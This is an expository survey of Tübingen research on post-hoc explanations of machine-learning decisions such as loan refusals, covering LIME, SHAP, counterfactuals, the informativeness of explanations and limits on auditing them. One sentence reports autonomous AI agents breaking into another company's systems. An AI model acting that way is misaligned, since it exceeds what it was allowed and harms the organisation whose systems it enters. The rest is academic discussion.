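# Tübingen research on post-hoc explanations of machine-learning decisions and their limits in law and adversarial settings

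## Three positions on explaining a black-box decision

Explainable machine learning develops methods for giving reasons for the output of trained models. Many of its standard examples concern decisions about people, such as a bank refusing a loan. The applicant asks why, and the bank runs an algorithm that produces a reason, for instance that the applicant's income was too low. Researchers disagree about the value of such reasons. Some think they give the applicant something to act on, while others think the bank should have used a simpler model that people can read directly. A group at the University of Tübingen in Germany has argued since 2022 that these reasons are useful to engineers and scientists but unsuitable when the bank and the applicant want different things.

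The basic terms come from the Tübingen group's first paper on the subject, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. The model that the bank has trained on past cases is a decision function f, which turns a person's recorded features x (age, income, credit history, often dozens or hundreds of entries) into a score or a yes/no decision f(x). It is a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. A local post-hoc explanation is an account of a single decision, computed afterwards by an algorithm that works on the finished model. The bank is the explanation provider, and the explanation recipient is the applicant or someone acting for them.

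In a cooperative context, all parties want the most useful explanation possible. This is true of a programmer debugging her own model, and mostly true of a company building a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, the provider and recipient of the explanation have opposing interests, even if the provider is honest. For example, an applicant refused by a bank may want to show that the refusal was discriminatory, while the bank would prefer that nobody could show this.

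Four kinds of explanation come up throughout the dispute. LIME generates many altered copies of the applicant's record, collects the model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. It returns a short list of features with a positive or negative number for each. SHAP also returns a number for each feature, but it compares the applicant with a reference dataset of other people and divides the difference between the applicant's score and the dataset's average score among the features. Explanations that give each feature a number are called feature attributions. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to the other decision, for example that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had 10,000 euros more income. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 20,000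 euros and no guarantor", for which the model mostly gives the same decision whenever the rule is met.

### The case for post-hoc explanations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, starting from the observation that people will not use a model they do not trust. They consider high accuracy weak evidence that a model deserves trust, since test data often differ from the data it encounters in use. A doctor can do more with a flu prediction if the software shows her that sneezing and headache counted for it and the absence of fatigue counted against it, because she can use her medical knowledge to judge whether those reasons make sense.

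Ribeiro and colleagues' most persuasive example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This problem was not visible in the accuracy figure. LIME also needs only a model's outputs, so it works for any model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no explanation can be completely faithful without describing the whole model, and they ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case in question.

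In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) take the side of the person affected by the decision, rather than that of the doctor or the engineer, who both want a model that works. The affected person may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one next time. Describing the model's insides would help little, because leading neural networks already had more than ten million parameters at the time and human working memory holds around seven items. A counterfactual instead describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant. Someone who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan can check whether the bank had the income right, or try to earn more. The bank reveals no code and no other customer's data. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect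 counterfactuals to reconcile the interests of both sides, whereas a duty to open the model would conflict with trade secrecy.

They also show how to compute a counterfactual. The algorithm leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for the nearest input that gives the desired output, so somebody has to decide what "nearest" means. They tested this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. They asked what would lower one student's predicted result from a little above average to the average. Under a plain distance measure, the answer was an earlier grade average of 1.5 instead of 3.1, with the exam score almost unchanged. When they rescaled each feature by how widely it varies among students and favoured changing few features, the answer for the same network was an exam score of 34 instead of 39, with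 the grades unchanged. For the two Black students in the table, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. A single counterfactual may also name something the applicant cannot change, so they recommend offering several. They doubt that laypeople can use local approximations such as LIME. The two founding papers of the post-hoc position therefore differ on which explanation an applicant should get.

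### The case for models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explaining black boxes is a mistake from the start, because any such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may use quite different features from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending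 on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better. She calls a necessary trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as credit or court records. In a project on New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results let her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved performance much more. The recidivism tool COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. A model of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. The obstacle she takes most seriously is that it is hard to charge for three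 rules anyone can copy.

This case is strongest for decisions like the loan example and weaker for images and text, as Rudin's own recent work reflects. She co-wrote Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), *Position*, which favours interpretable models where they are feasible but accepts that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further, applying the programme of building readable models to language models and adding the objection that even faithful post-hoc explanations can be arbitrary.

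### The Tübingen position

The 2022 paper's four authors are the machine-learning researchers Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, the lawyer Michèle Finck and the philosopher Eric Raidl. Von Luxburg, who holds Tübingen's chair for the theory of machine learning, had already published a mathematical analysis of LIME with Damien Garreau in 2020. The Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", a Tübingen research centre funded by the German Research Foundation, partly funded the work.

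Bordt and colleagues accept the newsgroup example. They expect post-hoc explanations to remain useful for debugging and scientific discovery, which is consistent with a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues of 34 researchers and practitioners who had experience with explanation methods. About 77% had found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, mostly for understanding data, building trust and debugging. Only 8.8% named regulatory compliance as a goal. The sample is small, and because it consists of people who produce explanations, it doesn't show how refused applicants fare.

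The 2022 paper identifies two things people hope explanations will do for the applicant, build trust and enable action, and finds both in the philosophical and the legal literature.

The hope that explanations will build trust rests on an analogy with human experts. When we dislike an expert's decision, we ask for her reasons, compare them with our idea of good judgement, and trust her more if they hold up. But this depends on repeated dealings. An expert who expects to deal with us again has a motive to give her real reasons, since we may discover a false one and trust her less. It also requires that we, or somebody we appoint, can test what she says. A refused applicant usually gets one explanation and cannot test it, and the bank loses little with that applicant if the explanation is misleading.

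Acting on an explanation also requires it to be true, and more directly. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal, or to succeed next year, needs to know what the refusal actually depended on. A false explanation misleads the applicant in either case, and the bank might even have designed it to make the decision impossible to challenge. So both hopes depend on a true explanation, which the provider has little reason to give in an adversarial context. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues warn in their plain-language account, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022), that explanations can become a smokescreen.

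One could reply that the exchange is one-off only for the applicant. A bank issues thousands of explanations, which customers, journalists or a regulator could collect and compare. Comparison would restore some of the pressure that keeps human experts honest, but only if it can expose a bad explanation. The Tübingen researchers think it mostly cannot, because their experiments found many plausible explanations for the same decision, and a bank can pick the one that suits it without inventing anything. Their conclusion depends on both the philosophical argument that a provider has a motive to do this and the technical finding that it can.

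The 2022 paper only partly supports Rudin's position that lenders should use interpretable models instead of black boxes. It argues that forbidding black boxes is the only solution if society is unwilling to leave any discretion to whoever runs them, but its authors worried that a ban could hold back innovation. They expected simple models to resist manipulation better, but they knew of no research that had examined such models in an adversarial setting.

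Later evidence complicates the expectation. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, found that the supposed robustness of interpretable-by-design image networks is doubtful and had never been comprehensively tested, although image networks are very different from a short list of lending rules. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) builds an adversary into the training. One component selects the features that justify each answer, while another searches for features that would mislead the classifier. When the researchers switched off the adversary and penalised the selecting component for showing a person's sex, it encoded sex in its choice of features, selecting education for men and working hours for women. A heavier penalty hid sex but reduced accuracy to 0.45, close to chance.

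*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025), from Rudin's own group, considers a lender that uses readable rules but does not want competitors to reconstruct them. The method it proposes gives faithful explanations that reveal as little as possible. For example, if the rule refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, the lender may tell a 19-year-old refused under this rule that the reason was an income below 5,000 and an age of 20 or under. This is faithful by the paper's definition because it contains every condition of the rule that the model applied. Yet the applicant could conclude that waiting two years would help, which it would not. Publishing a simple model removes most of the provider's freedom in choosing explanations, but if the model stays secret, the conflict of interests returns in a milder form.

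### How the group's view developed

The 2022 argument depends on a conflict of interests. Three of its authors later raised a difficulty that arises even when everyone is on the same side. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) propose treating an explanation as a statistic of a function. An average reduces a large dataset to one number. SHAP reduces a complicated decision function, a reference population and one person to a short list of numbers. Error rates and fairness measures are also statistics of functions. Rudin had already suggested "summary statistics" as a more honest name for explanations. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg take the name seriously and ask what question an explanation answers, as statisticians do for any statistic.

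They say that a statistic has an interpretation if it puts an intuitive idea into formal terms and the link between the two is clear. Nobody can strictly prove such a link, but one can argue for it. With computability, for example, several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which suggests that they had all captured the same idea. Counterfactuals have an interpretation because they show what would have to change to get a different decision, and anchors have one too. Feature attributions are meant to show which features were important, but different methods give very different answers for the same decision, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea. They also make it easy for a user to mistake a zero next to "sex" for proof that the model ignores sex. Trained scientists regularly misinterpret even the p-value, which has an agreed meaning.

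The practical advice is that anyone who proposes an explanation method should state which questions it can and cannot answer. The authors consider "Can I trust this model?" too broad for any single statistic, which puts them at odds with the founding argument for LIME. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is fair should compute a fairness measure directly. The same limits apply to readable models. Inspecting a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature will show whether it rates pneumonia patients as high-risk, but not whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once in use.

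This criticism is broader than the one from 2022 because it also applies to a scientist working alone, but it is gentler on counterfactuals. They remain a problem in the loan case, where the bank can still choose which of several clear counterfactuals to provide, as the law-school example suggests. The tone also softened between versions. The first, from February 2024, was titled *Statistics without Interpretation* and opened with the complaint. The final version, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, opens with the parallel to statistics.

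By then the group had turned to proofs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines when an explanation tells its recipient anything about the model beyond the decision itself. Von Luxburg also obtained a German Research Foundation (DFG) grant for a project running from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2028. According to the DFG's *Theoretical guarantees for explainable machine learning*, the project aims to prove mathematical guarantees for local post-hoc explanations, especially feature attributions, and to find out which assumptions those guarantees need. The University of Tübingen's text of the same title gives two reasons for the work: EU regulation that seeks transparency through explanations, and scientists in other fields who use explanations to "confirm" that their models are trustworthy.

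## Does an explanation reveal why the model decided?

Bordt and colleagues argue that when a complicated model makes a decision, such as a bank's refusal of an applicant, there is generally no reason to find, or at least no single one. Part of the problem is that an explanation algorithm can only select from recorded features. If a model predicts a disease from age and blood pressure, but the actual cause is smoking, which the data leave out, the algorithm might select age. This limitation affects a well-meaning doctor as much as a bank.

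Bordt and colleagues make the stronger claim that even an expert who inspects every step of the model's calculation will not find a "true internal reason" for the refusal, because mathematics offers no unique way to divide the result of a complicated function among its inputs. LIME roughly measures how steeply the score changes with each feature for values near the applicant's, while SHAP compares her with other people. One can also retrain the model without a feature, or measure how far a feature would have to move before the decision flipped. These methods are all sensible, but they give different answers. Bordt and colleagues compare this to clustering, where an algorithm sorts data into groups without a correct answer, so it makes little sense to ask which of two reasonable groupings is more correct.

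Many statements about a model are plainly true or false, for example that a particular applicant would have received the loan with 10,000 euros more income. But no fact makes one of the many true statements *the* reason for the decision.

### Four choices behind an explanation

Somebody has to choose how to explain a decision, and Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference dataset.

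To show how the choice of explanation method affects the result, the Tübingen researchers used Adult-Income, a dataset from the 1994 US census with 12 features per person. They trained a gradient boosted tree, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it was right on 87% of the test cases. They then explained its prediction for one person in four ways: with two versions of SHAP, with LIME, and with feature attributions computed by DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first. On a second census task, with eight features, the SHAP and LIME explanations agreed closely for some people and not at all for others, and in many cases they agreed on only some features.

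Counterfactuals alone can give many explanations of the same decision. On German Credit, a dataset with 20 features about borrowers, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual, all true of the same model.

LIME's output also depends on its parameters, such as how many altered copies of the record it generates and how quickly their weight falls with distance from the original. Researchers have found principled defaults for some of these settings, and they can discard a method whose output stays the same when the model changes. Many choices still remain. Bordt and colleagues cite a survey that fits 25 existing methods into a single framework, and they see no fundamental reason to reject any of them.

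A model's decision boundary is the surface that separates the inputs it accepts from those it rejects, and models with quite different boundaries can be about equally accurate. On a dataset of diabetes patients with ten features, a linear regression was right 71% of the time and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, 74%. The two agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP gave them different values for a patient on whom they agreed. On German Credit, a boosted tree was 76% accurate and a logistic regression 74%, but fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the boosted tree also worked for the logistic regression.

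Different models should get different explanations, so these comparisons do not show that any explanation misdescribes its own model. They matter because the bank picks the model, and an outsider would struggle to argue that it should have picked another one with the same accuracy. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proposes that researchers who use explanations to learn about their data treat disagreement among equally accurate models as a warning that any one explanation may misrepresent the data. This is sensible advice for researchers, but the applicant wants to know about the particular model that refused them.

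A comparison on breast-cancer data suggests that an explanation can also change too little when the model changes. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression on 30 measurements of cell nuclei and reached 96% accuracy. When they retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 36%, but the SHAP values of the two models were hard to tell apart. I would find this more convincing if the figures showed the raw values.

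Bordt and colleagues scaled each set of attributions so that its absolute values add up to 1. This hides differences in overall size, which might have identified the model that had learned nothing.

In an invented example, a bank's score is income plus savings, in units of 10,000 euros. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 1 scores 4. For a weighted sum like this, SHAP gives each feature its weight (here 1) times the applicant's value minus the feature's average in the reference dataset.

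| Reference average (income, savings) | Average score | SHAP value for income | SHAP value for savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| (5, 1) | 6 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Both rows add up to −2, her score minus the average score. The explanation attributes the whole shortfall to her savings if it compares her with people who earn the same but have saved more, and to her income if it compares her with people who have saved the same but earn more. Neither answer is wrong, so explanations can be ambiguous even for a model this simple. The zero for income in the top row does not mean that the bank ignores income. In a similar toy case with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues changed the reference dataset from the person's own group to everybody, and almost the entire attribution moved from one feature to the other.

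All these experiments use standard models and small tables of 8 to 30 features. The authors selected the figures in the main text from the first test cases, but the supplement shows the first six for each comparison without selection, so readers can see that the disagreement is not confined to one unusual person. For feature attributions, the experiments provide only figures like these and no rate of disagreement across a dataset. The figures establish that large disagreements occur under ordinary conditions, but they give less information about how common they are.

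### Do the methods really contradict each other?

A specialist might object that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals measure different aspects of the model, so nobody should expect them to match. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection in a footnote and reply that this difference is their point. The applicant asked why the bank refused her, and each method addresses a different question instead.

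*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the approximation error. This helps explain why the methods disagree. An engineer who knows which neighbourhood she cares about can choose a method accordingly, but this helps the applicant less because the bank still decides which neighbourhood her explanation refers to.

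In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) accept the argument that a true internal reason generally does not exist, and add to the evidence on counterfactuals. They compared the output of nine counterfactual algorithms and variants for one refused applicant from the Australian Credit dataset. One found no counterfactual. Another changed only the entry for a bank account, another only the entry for other investments, and another changed all fourteen features, including sex. Switching algorithms could therefore bring any feature into the explanation. Goethals and colleagues warn that a provider could deliberately exploit this freedom while giving explanations that are all technically correct.

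Like Wachter and colleagues, they think several counterfactuals may help a loan applicant more than a single one. They also cite research in which most developers used arbitrary rules, such as personal preference, to choose between conflicting explanations, so the choice can be arbitrary even when nobody intends to mislead.

### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and three colleagues, including Bordt and von Luxburg, argue that even a better method could not produce informative explanations in general. Their 2025 paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, was originally titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start from the conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple.

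The proof of a version of this claim defines a useful explanation by which models it lets the recipient rule out. Faithfulness to the model is not enough, because an "explanation" that merely repeats the decision is perfectly faithful but worthless. The recipient starts with a class F of models the bank might be using, for example all decision trees. Her score narrows F to the models that would have given her that score. The explanation narrows it further, to the models that would also have produced the same explanation. If this second step removes at least one model, the explanation is non-trivial. It is informative only if the remaining set is strictly less complex than the set that fits the score alone.

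They measure complexity by the ability to fit random labels, a standard quantity called Rademacher complexity:

R_n(F) = E [ sup over g in F of (1/n) · (σ₁g(x₁) + … + σₙg(xₙ)) ]

To compute this measure, we draw n people at random and toss a coin to give each a label σ of +1 or −1. We then find the model in F whose scores best match those labels, and average the quality of the match over many draws. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any labels gets 1, and a class with a single model gets 0. So an explanation is informative if it leaves a set of models that is worse at fitting random labels.

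For example, suppose the applicant knows that the model is linear, so the score is a weighted sum of her features plus a constant, and the explanation is the gradient, meaning the slope of the score in each feature. Her score and the slopes leave only one candidate model, so the complexity falls to zero.

If the model can instead deviate very slightly from a straight line, in wiggles of any steepness, its slope at the applicant's position depends on the wiggle there. The proof takes the model that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around her until its slope there matches the explanation. This region can be small enough to exclude all n sampled people, so the model fits their labels as well as before. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out many models, but the remaining ones can fit random labels just as well.

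The other kinds of explanation show the same pattern. The table gives Günther and colleagues' main results for models with bounded scores.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slopes are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
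| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | even a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that names some input with the other decision | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that names the nearest such input | – | even a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The SHAP result is the least obvious, because SHAP uses the model's scores across the whole population, so a small change near the applicant is not enough to produce the required SHAP values. Her values depend on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one feature value with her. A tree of unlimited depth can fit the random labels of any finite sample inside regions so small that they contain no inputs sharing a feature value with her. The rest of the tree can still produce the required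 SHAP values. If fitting the sample uses all the regions available to a tree of limited depth, the tree can no longer reach every average score, and the SHAP values rule out some fits.

The negative results don't apply to anchors without exceptions or nearest counterfactuals, because these guarantee the decision throughout a region. If no closer input gets the other decision, everybody within that distance gets the same decision as the applicant. Practical counterfactual algorithms don't guarantee this, since they search for some nearby input and may miss a nearer one. A provider can also add a regional guarantee to a gradient explanation by stating a radius around the applicant and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within it. Günther and colleagues prove that such locally stable explanations are informative for any differentiable model with bounded slopes, although the gradient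 alone would not be.

Members of the group had earlier proved more encouraging results. Garreau and von Luxburg showed in 2020 that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model. In 2023, Bordt and von Luxburg showed that SHAP recovers the parts of an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. For example, the SHAP value for savings is the height of the savings curve at the applicant's savings, minus the curve's average height.

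Yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models if each curve may be a tree of any depth. The two results are compatible. In the invented example, an applicant who knows that the score is a weighted sum and that average savings are 3 can divide −2 by 1 − 3 to get the weight of 1, and so work out how much another 10,000 euros of savings would change her score. If the savings curve may jump anywhere, she can learn from the −2 only the curve's height at her present savings.

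### How far the theorem reaches

How much an explanation reveals depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. A gradient can be informative if the model is known to be a polynomial of limited degree, but uninformative if the polynomial could have any degree. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example of how knowing the model class can help. In it, a rule approves one gender only above an income of 50,000 and the other only up to that income. No linear model can reproduce this pattern, so if a bank claimed to use a linear model, explanations that followed the pattern would contradict the claim. Without knowing the model class, a recipient would have no such claim to check the explanations against.

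The theorem also doesn't measure how informative an explanation is, because any strict reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with the limit on how fast a model's slopes may change. When the limit is zero, the model is linear and the gradient reveals everything. As the limit grows without bound, the information disappears. They do not know which values in between leave enough information for practical use. For trees of depth at most d, the SHAP proof uses at least 2^d sample points, which is over a million when d is 20. An explanation that becomes informative only with that many points may be of no use to an applicant.

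Real models may also be simpler than the function classes in the negative results. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations provide no tangible information about black boxes such as deep neural networks and large random forests, but their theorems concern all differentiable functions or all trees, and training produces only some of these. They themselves note that some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, so a hard task does not always require a wildly varying function. The SHAP theorem for deep trees also assumes continuously distributed features, which means that two people almost never share an exact value, whereas credit records contain many yes/no entries that many people share. For functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid, they prove that SHAP is informative, though again only with a very large sample.

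The authors discuss a more basic objection, that a local explanation is supposed to account for one decision, not to help anyone reconstruct the model. They reply that every practical method probes the model at other inputs, so its output necessarily narrows down how the model could behave there. Judging an explanation by what it reveals about other inputs seems right for an applicant who wants to succeed next year, because she needs to know how the model would treat an application different from her present one.

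The further claim that an explanation must be informative to be useful is harder to accept. A counterfactual that names a single input that would get the other decision is uninformative about a rich class of models. But a rejected applicant who reaches exactly that input will get the loan, provided the bank keeps the model. The claim has some support, because she will rarely reach it exactly. By the time she has saved the money she is a year older, and if the model could be any function, its decision for a 40-year-old implies nothing about a 41-year-old.

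The theorem does not prove the 2022 claim that there is no unique reason. In the invented example, the model is linear and SHAP can be highly informative about it, yet two reference datasets still give different answers. The theorem identifies a further problem, which remains even when the provider is honest and everyone has agreed on the method. According to Günther and colleagues, collecting more explanations does not remove this problem if each one is uninformative. For gradients, this is because the same bending works around any finite number of applicants.

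Günther and colleagues assume that explanations are computed perfectly, while *The Query Channel* (2026) examines what gets lost in the computation. LIME and the common version of SHAP hide features at random and observe the model's output, which may fail to recover a simple, valid explanation even where one exists. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* proves that an exact explanation, together with everything needed to apply and check it, cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the model's behavior on the recorded inputs. Local and approximate explanations can be shorter, but only if it is also simple to state where they apply and where they fail.

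Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could supply the missing information by disclosing how simple or robust the model is, or by explaining a whole region of inputs instead of a single point. The applicant could then reason from this information, but she would have to trust the bank to report it accurately.

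## Can an outsider check the explanation?

When a bank tells a refused applicant that her income was too low, she cannot check whether that is why the model refused her. An examiner acting for her could find out by submitting inputs to the model and comparing its decisions with the explanation. But Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs the explanation. If the examiner suspects sex discrimination, she can change the sex on an application and see whether the decision changes.

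Suppose the examiner can only query the model. She knows which features it uses and can request the decision and explanation for any real or hypothetical applicant, but she can't see the code or the training data. She can check whether the explanations are consistent, for example whether changing a supposedly decisive feature changes the decision, or whether two almost identical applicants get similar explanations. She can also build her own reference dataset and compare the model's approval rates for men and women. Bordt and colleagues advise her to test the model this way and ignore the explanations, because the bank has no incentive to choose explanations that reveal discrimination. They leave open which legally relevant properties she can establish through queries.

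Recent experiments suggest that an outsider can find many flaws in a model by querying it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk at a particular age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The language model GPT-6 Astra examined each copy three times, seeing only its predictions, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It always found the underestimated group, the flaw closest to discrimination. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

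The flaws were large, and the prompt had listed the three kinds of problem to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that could be checked failed a test set in advance, mostly because the effects were real but small. Still, neither the language model nor the script used an explanation from a provider. Liu and Yang tried adding access to the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, for two networks, and it hardly improved the descriptions. Their companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), concludes that a vendor would not have to disclose the weights for such an audit.

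Queries are enough to measure the gap in approval rates between two groups, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how well an automated auditor could estimate this gap. When the auditing model was large enough, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

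If the bank also hands over its code and training data, the examiner can check whether it implemented its explanation method correctly, retrain the model with other settings, and generate her own explanations. According to Bordt and colleagues, this rules out outright manipulation. But she still has no standard for judging whether the bank chose the right method or model, so they again recommend testing the model itself. They think powerful tests are possible in principle, but leave open how much an examiner with limited time and money could achieve.

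Both cases depend on the examiner getting access, which companies often resist. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

### Pooling decisions and explanations

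Without query access, an advocacy group could still collect the letters a bank has sent to thousands of applicants and check whether the explanations fit the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many letters this would take.

"Auditing Local Explanations Is Hard" treats a local explanation for a person x as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region of inputs around x and g_x is a simple rule meant to match the model f inside that region. For an anchor such as "income below 20,000 euros and no guarantor", the region contains everybody who meets both conditions, and the rule is that the bank refuses them all. For LIME and gradient explanations, the region is roughly a ball around x, and the rule is a weighted sum of features with a cut-off.

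The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

L(E, f, x) = Pr[ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R_x ]

Here E is the explanation method and x′ is a person drawn at random from the population. If 50 people in the collected letters meet the anchor's conditions and the bank accepted 3 of them, the estimated local loss is 6%.

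The examiner then chooses a threshold γ, for example 10%, above which she considers an explanation unacceptable. The explainability loss is the share of the population whose explanations reach that threshold:

L_γ(E, f) = Pr[ L(E, f, x) ≥ γ ]

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use this instead of the average local loss because an average would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

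A provider can always achieve a local loss of zero by shrinking the region until it contains only the applicant, but the explanation then just repeats the decision she received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore measure the size of the regions by the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains.

The examiner in their framework receives a record, a decision and an explanation for each of n randomly drawn people, and has to estimate the explainability loss. The number of people she needs grows roughly as 1/λ. To see why, suppose an applicant's region contains one person in 10,000. Among 1,000 other letters, she can expect 0.1 from that region, so she usually has nothing to compare the explanation with. Among 100,000 letters, she can expect ten.

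She might hope to combine weak evidence from many sparsely filled regions instead of waiting for any one region to fill up. The lower bound shows that this can fail. Let ε₁ be the relative error she tolerates in the threshold γ, ε₂ the error she tolerates in the final share, and ε the larger of the two. For every auditing procedure, there are a model and an explanation method with locality λ such that, if she has at most

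n = c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

people, her estimate misses the tolerated range with a probability of at least one third. The constants c₀ and c₁ do not depend on the case. The proof constructs many possible models that look exactly alike to an examiner until she has seen enough people, on the order of 1/ε, in the same region.

The matching upper bound comes from a simple procedure. The examiner splits her sample in two and uses the people in one part to test the explanations given to the other. Ignoring logarithmic factors, she needs at most about

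1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people. As the tolerances shrink, the exponent of λ in the lower bound approaches 1, so the two bounds agree on how the required data depend on locality.

### Three spheres

These bounds are a problem when explanations cover only small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where this is unavoidable. The population lies on three concentric spheres in a space with d features. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the other two lie slightly inside and slightly outside it. A randomly chosen person is equally likely to be on any of the three. The model rejects everybody on the middle sphere and accepts everybody else.

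Someone on the outer sphere is accepted, and the explanation she receives consists of a ball around her and a linear rule that divides the ball with a flat cut. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much within it for a flat cut to separate the accepted from the rejected. If the ball is small enough for the curvature not to matter, it contains hardly anyone. The paper proves that either the rule is wrong for at least 1/6 of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population.

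| Number of features d | Largest possible share if the rule errs on fewer than 1/6 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | about 1 in 1.16 billion |

With 20 features, as many as in the German Credit data, an examiner would on average have to collect more than a billion letters to find one other person in the applicant's region, but no bank has that many customers. Real borrowers do not lie on three spheres, so the example does not show how local the explanations of an actual lending model are. For practical methods, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rely mainly on an argument about images. They argue that the linear rule behind an explanation of one photograph is unlikely to classify other natural photographs correctly, so the region where it applies must be tiny.

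Some cases may also be easier to audit, because the lower bound shows only that every auditing procedure fails on some combination of model and explanations. The proof uses anchor-type explanations, so simplicity alone does not prevent this failure. But anchors on tables with few features can cover many people, because the method tries to make their regions large, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that such anchors can be both useful and auditable. Moreover, λ depends on the smallest region. If only 1% of applicants have tiny regions, an examiner could still judge the explanations of the other 99%. SHAP falls outside the framework because it is unclear which region or rule a list of SHAP values refers to. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) extends the theory for anchors and further supports the negative result when regions are very small.

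Passing the audit is also necessary but not sufficient for trust. A bank might refuse everyone with an income below 20,000 euros, and women with incomes up to 30,000. A woman earning 18,000 could get the anchor "income below 20,000", which has no exceptions and a local loss of zero. The anchor would not show that she must earn 10,000 euros more than a man in her position to avoid refusal.

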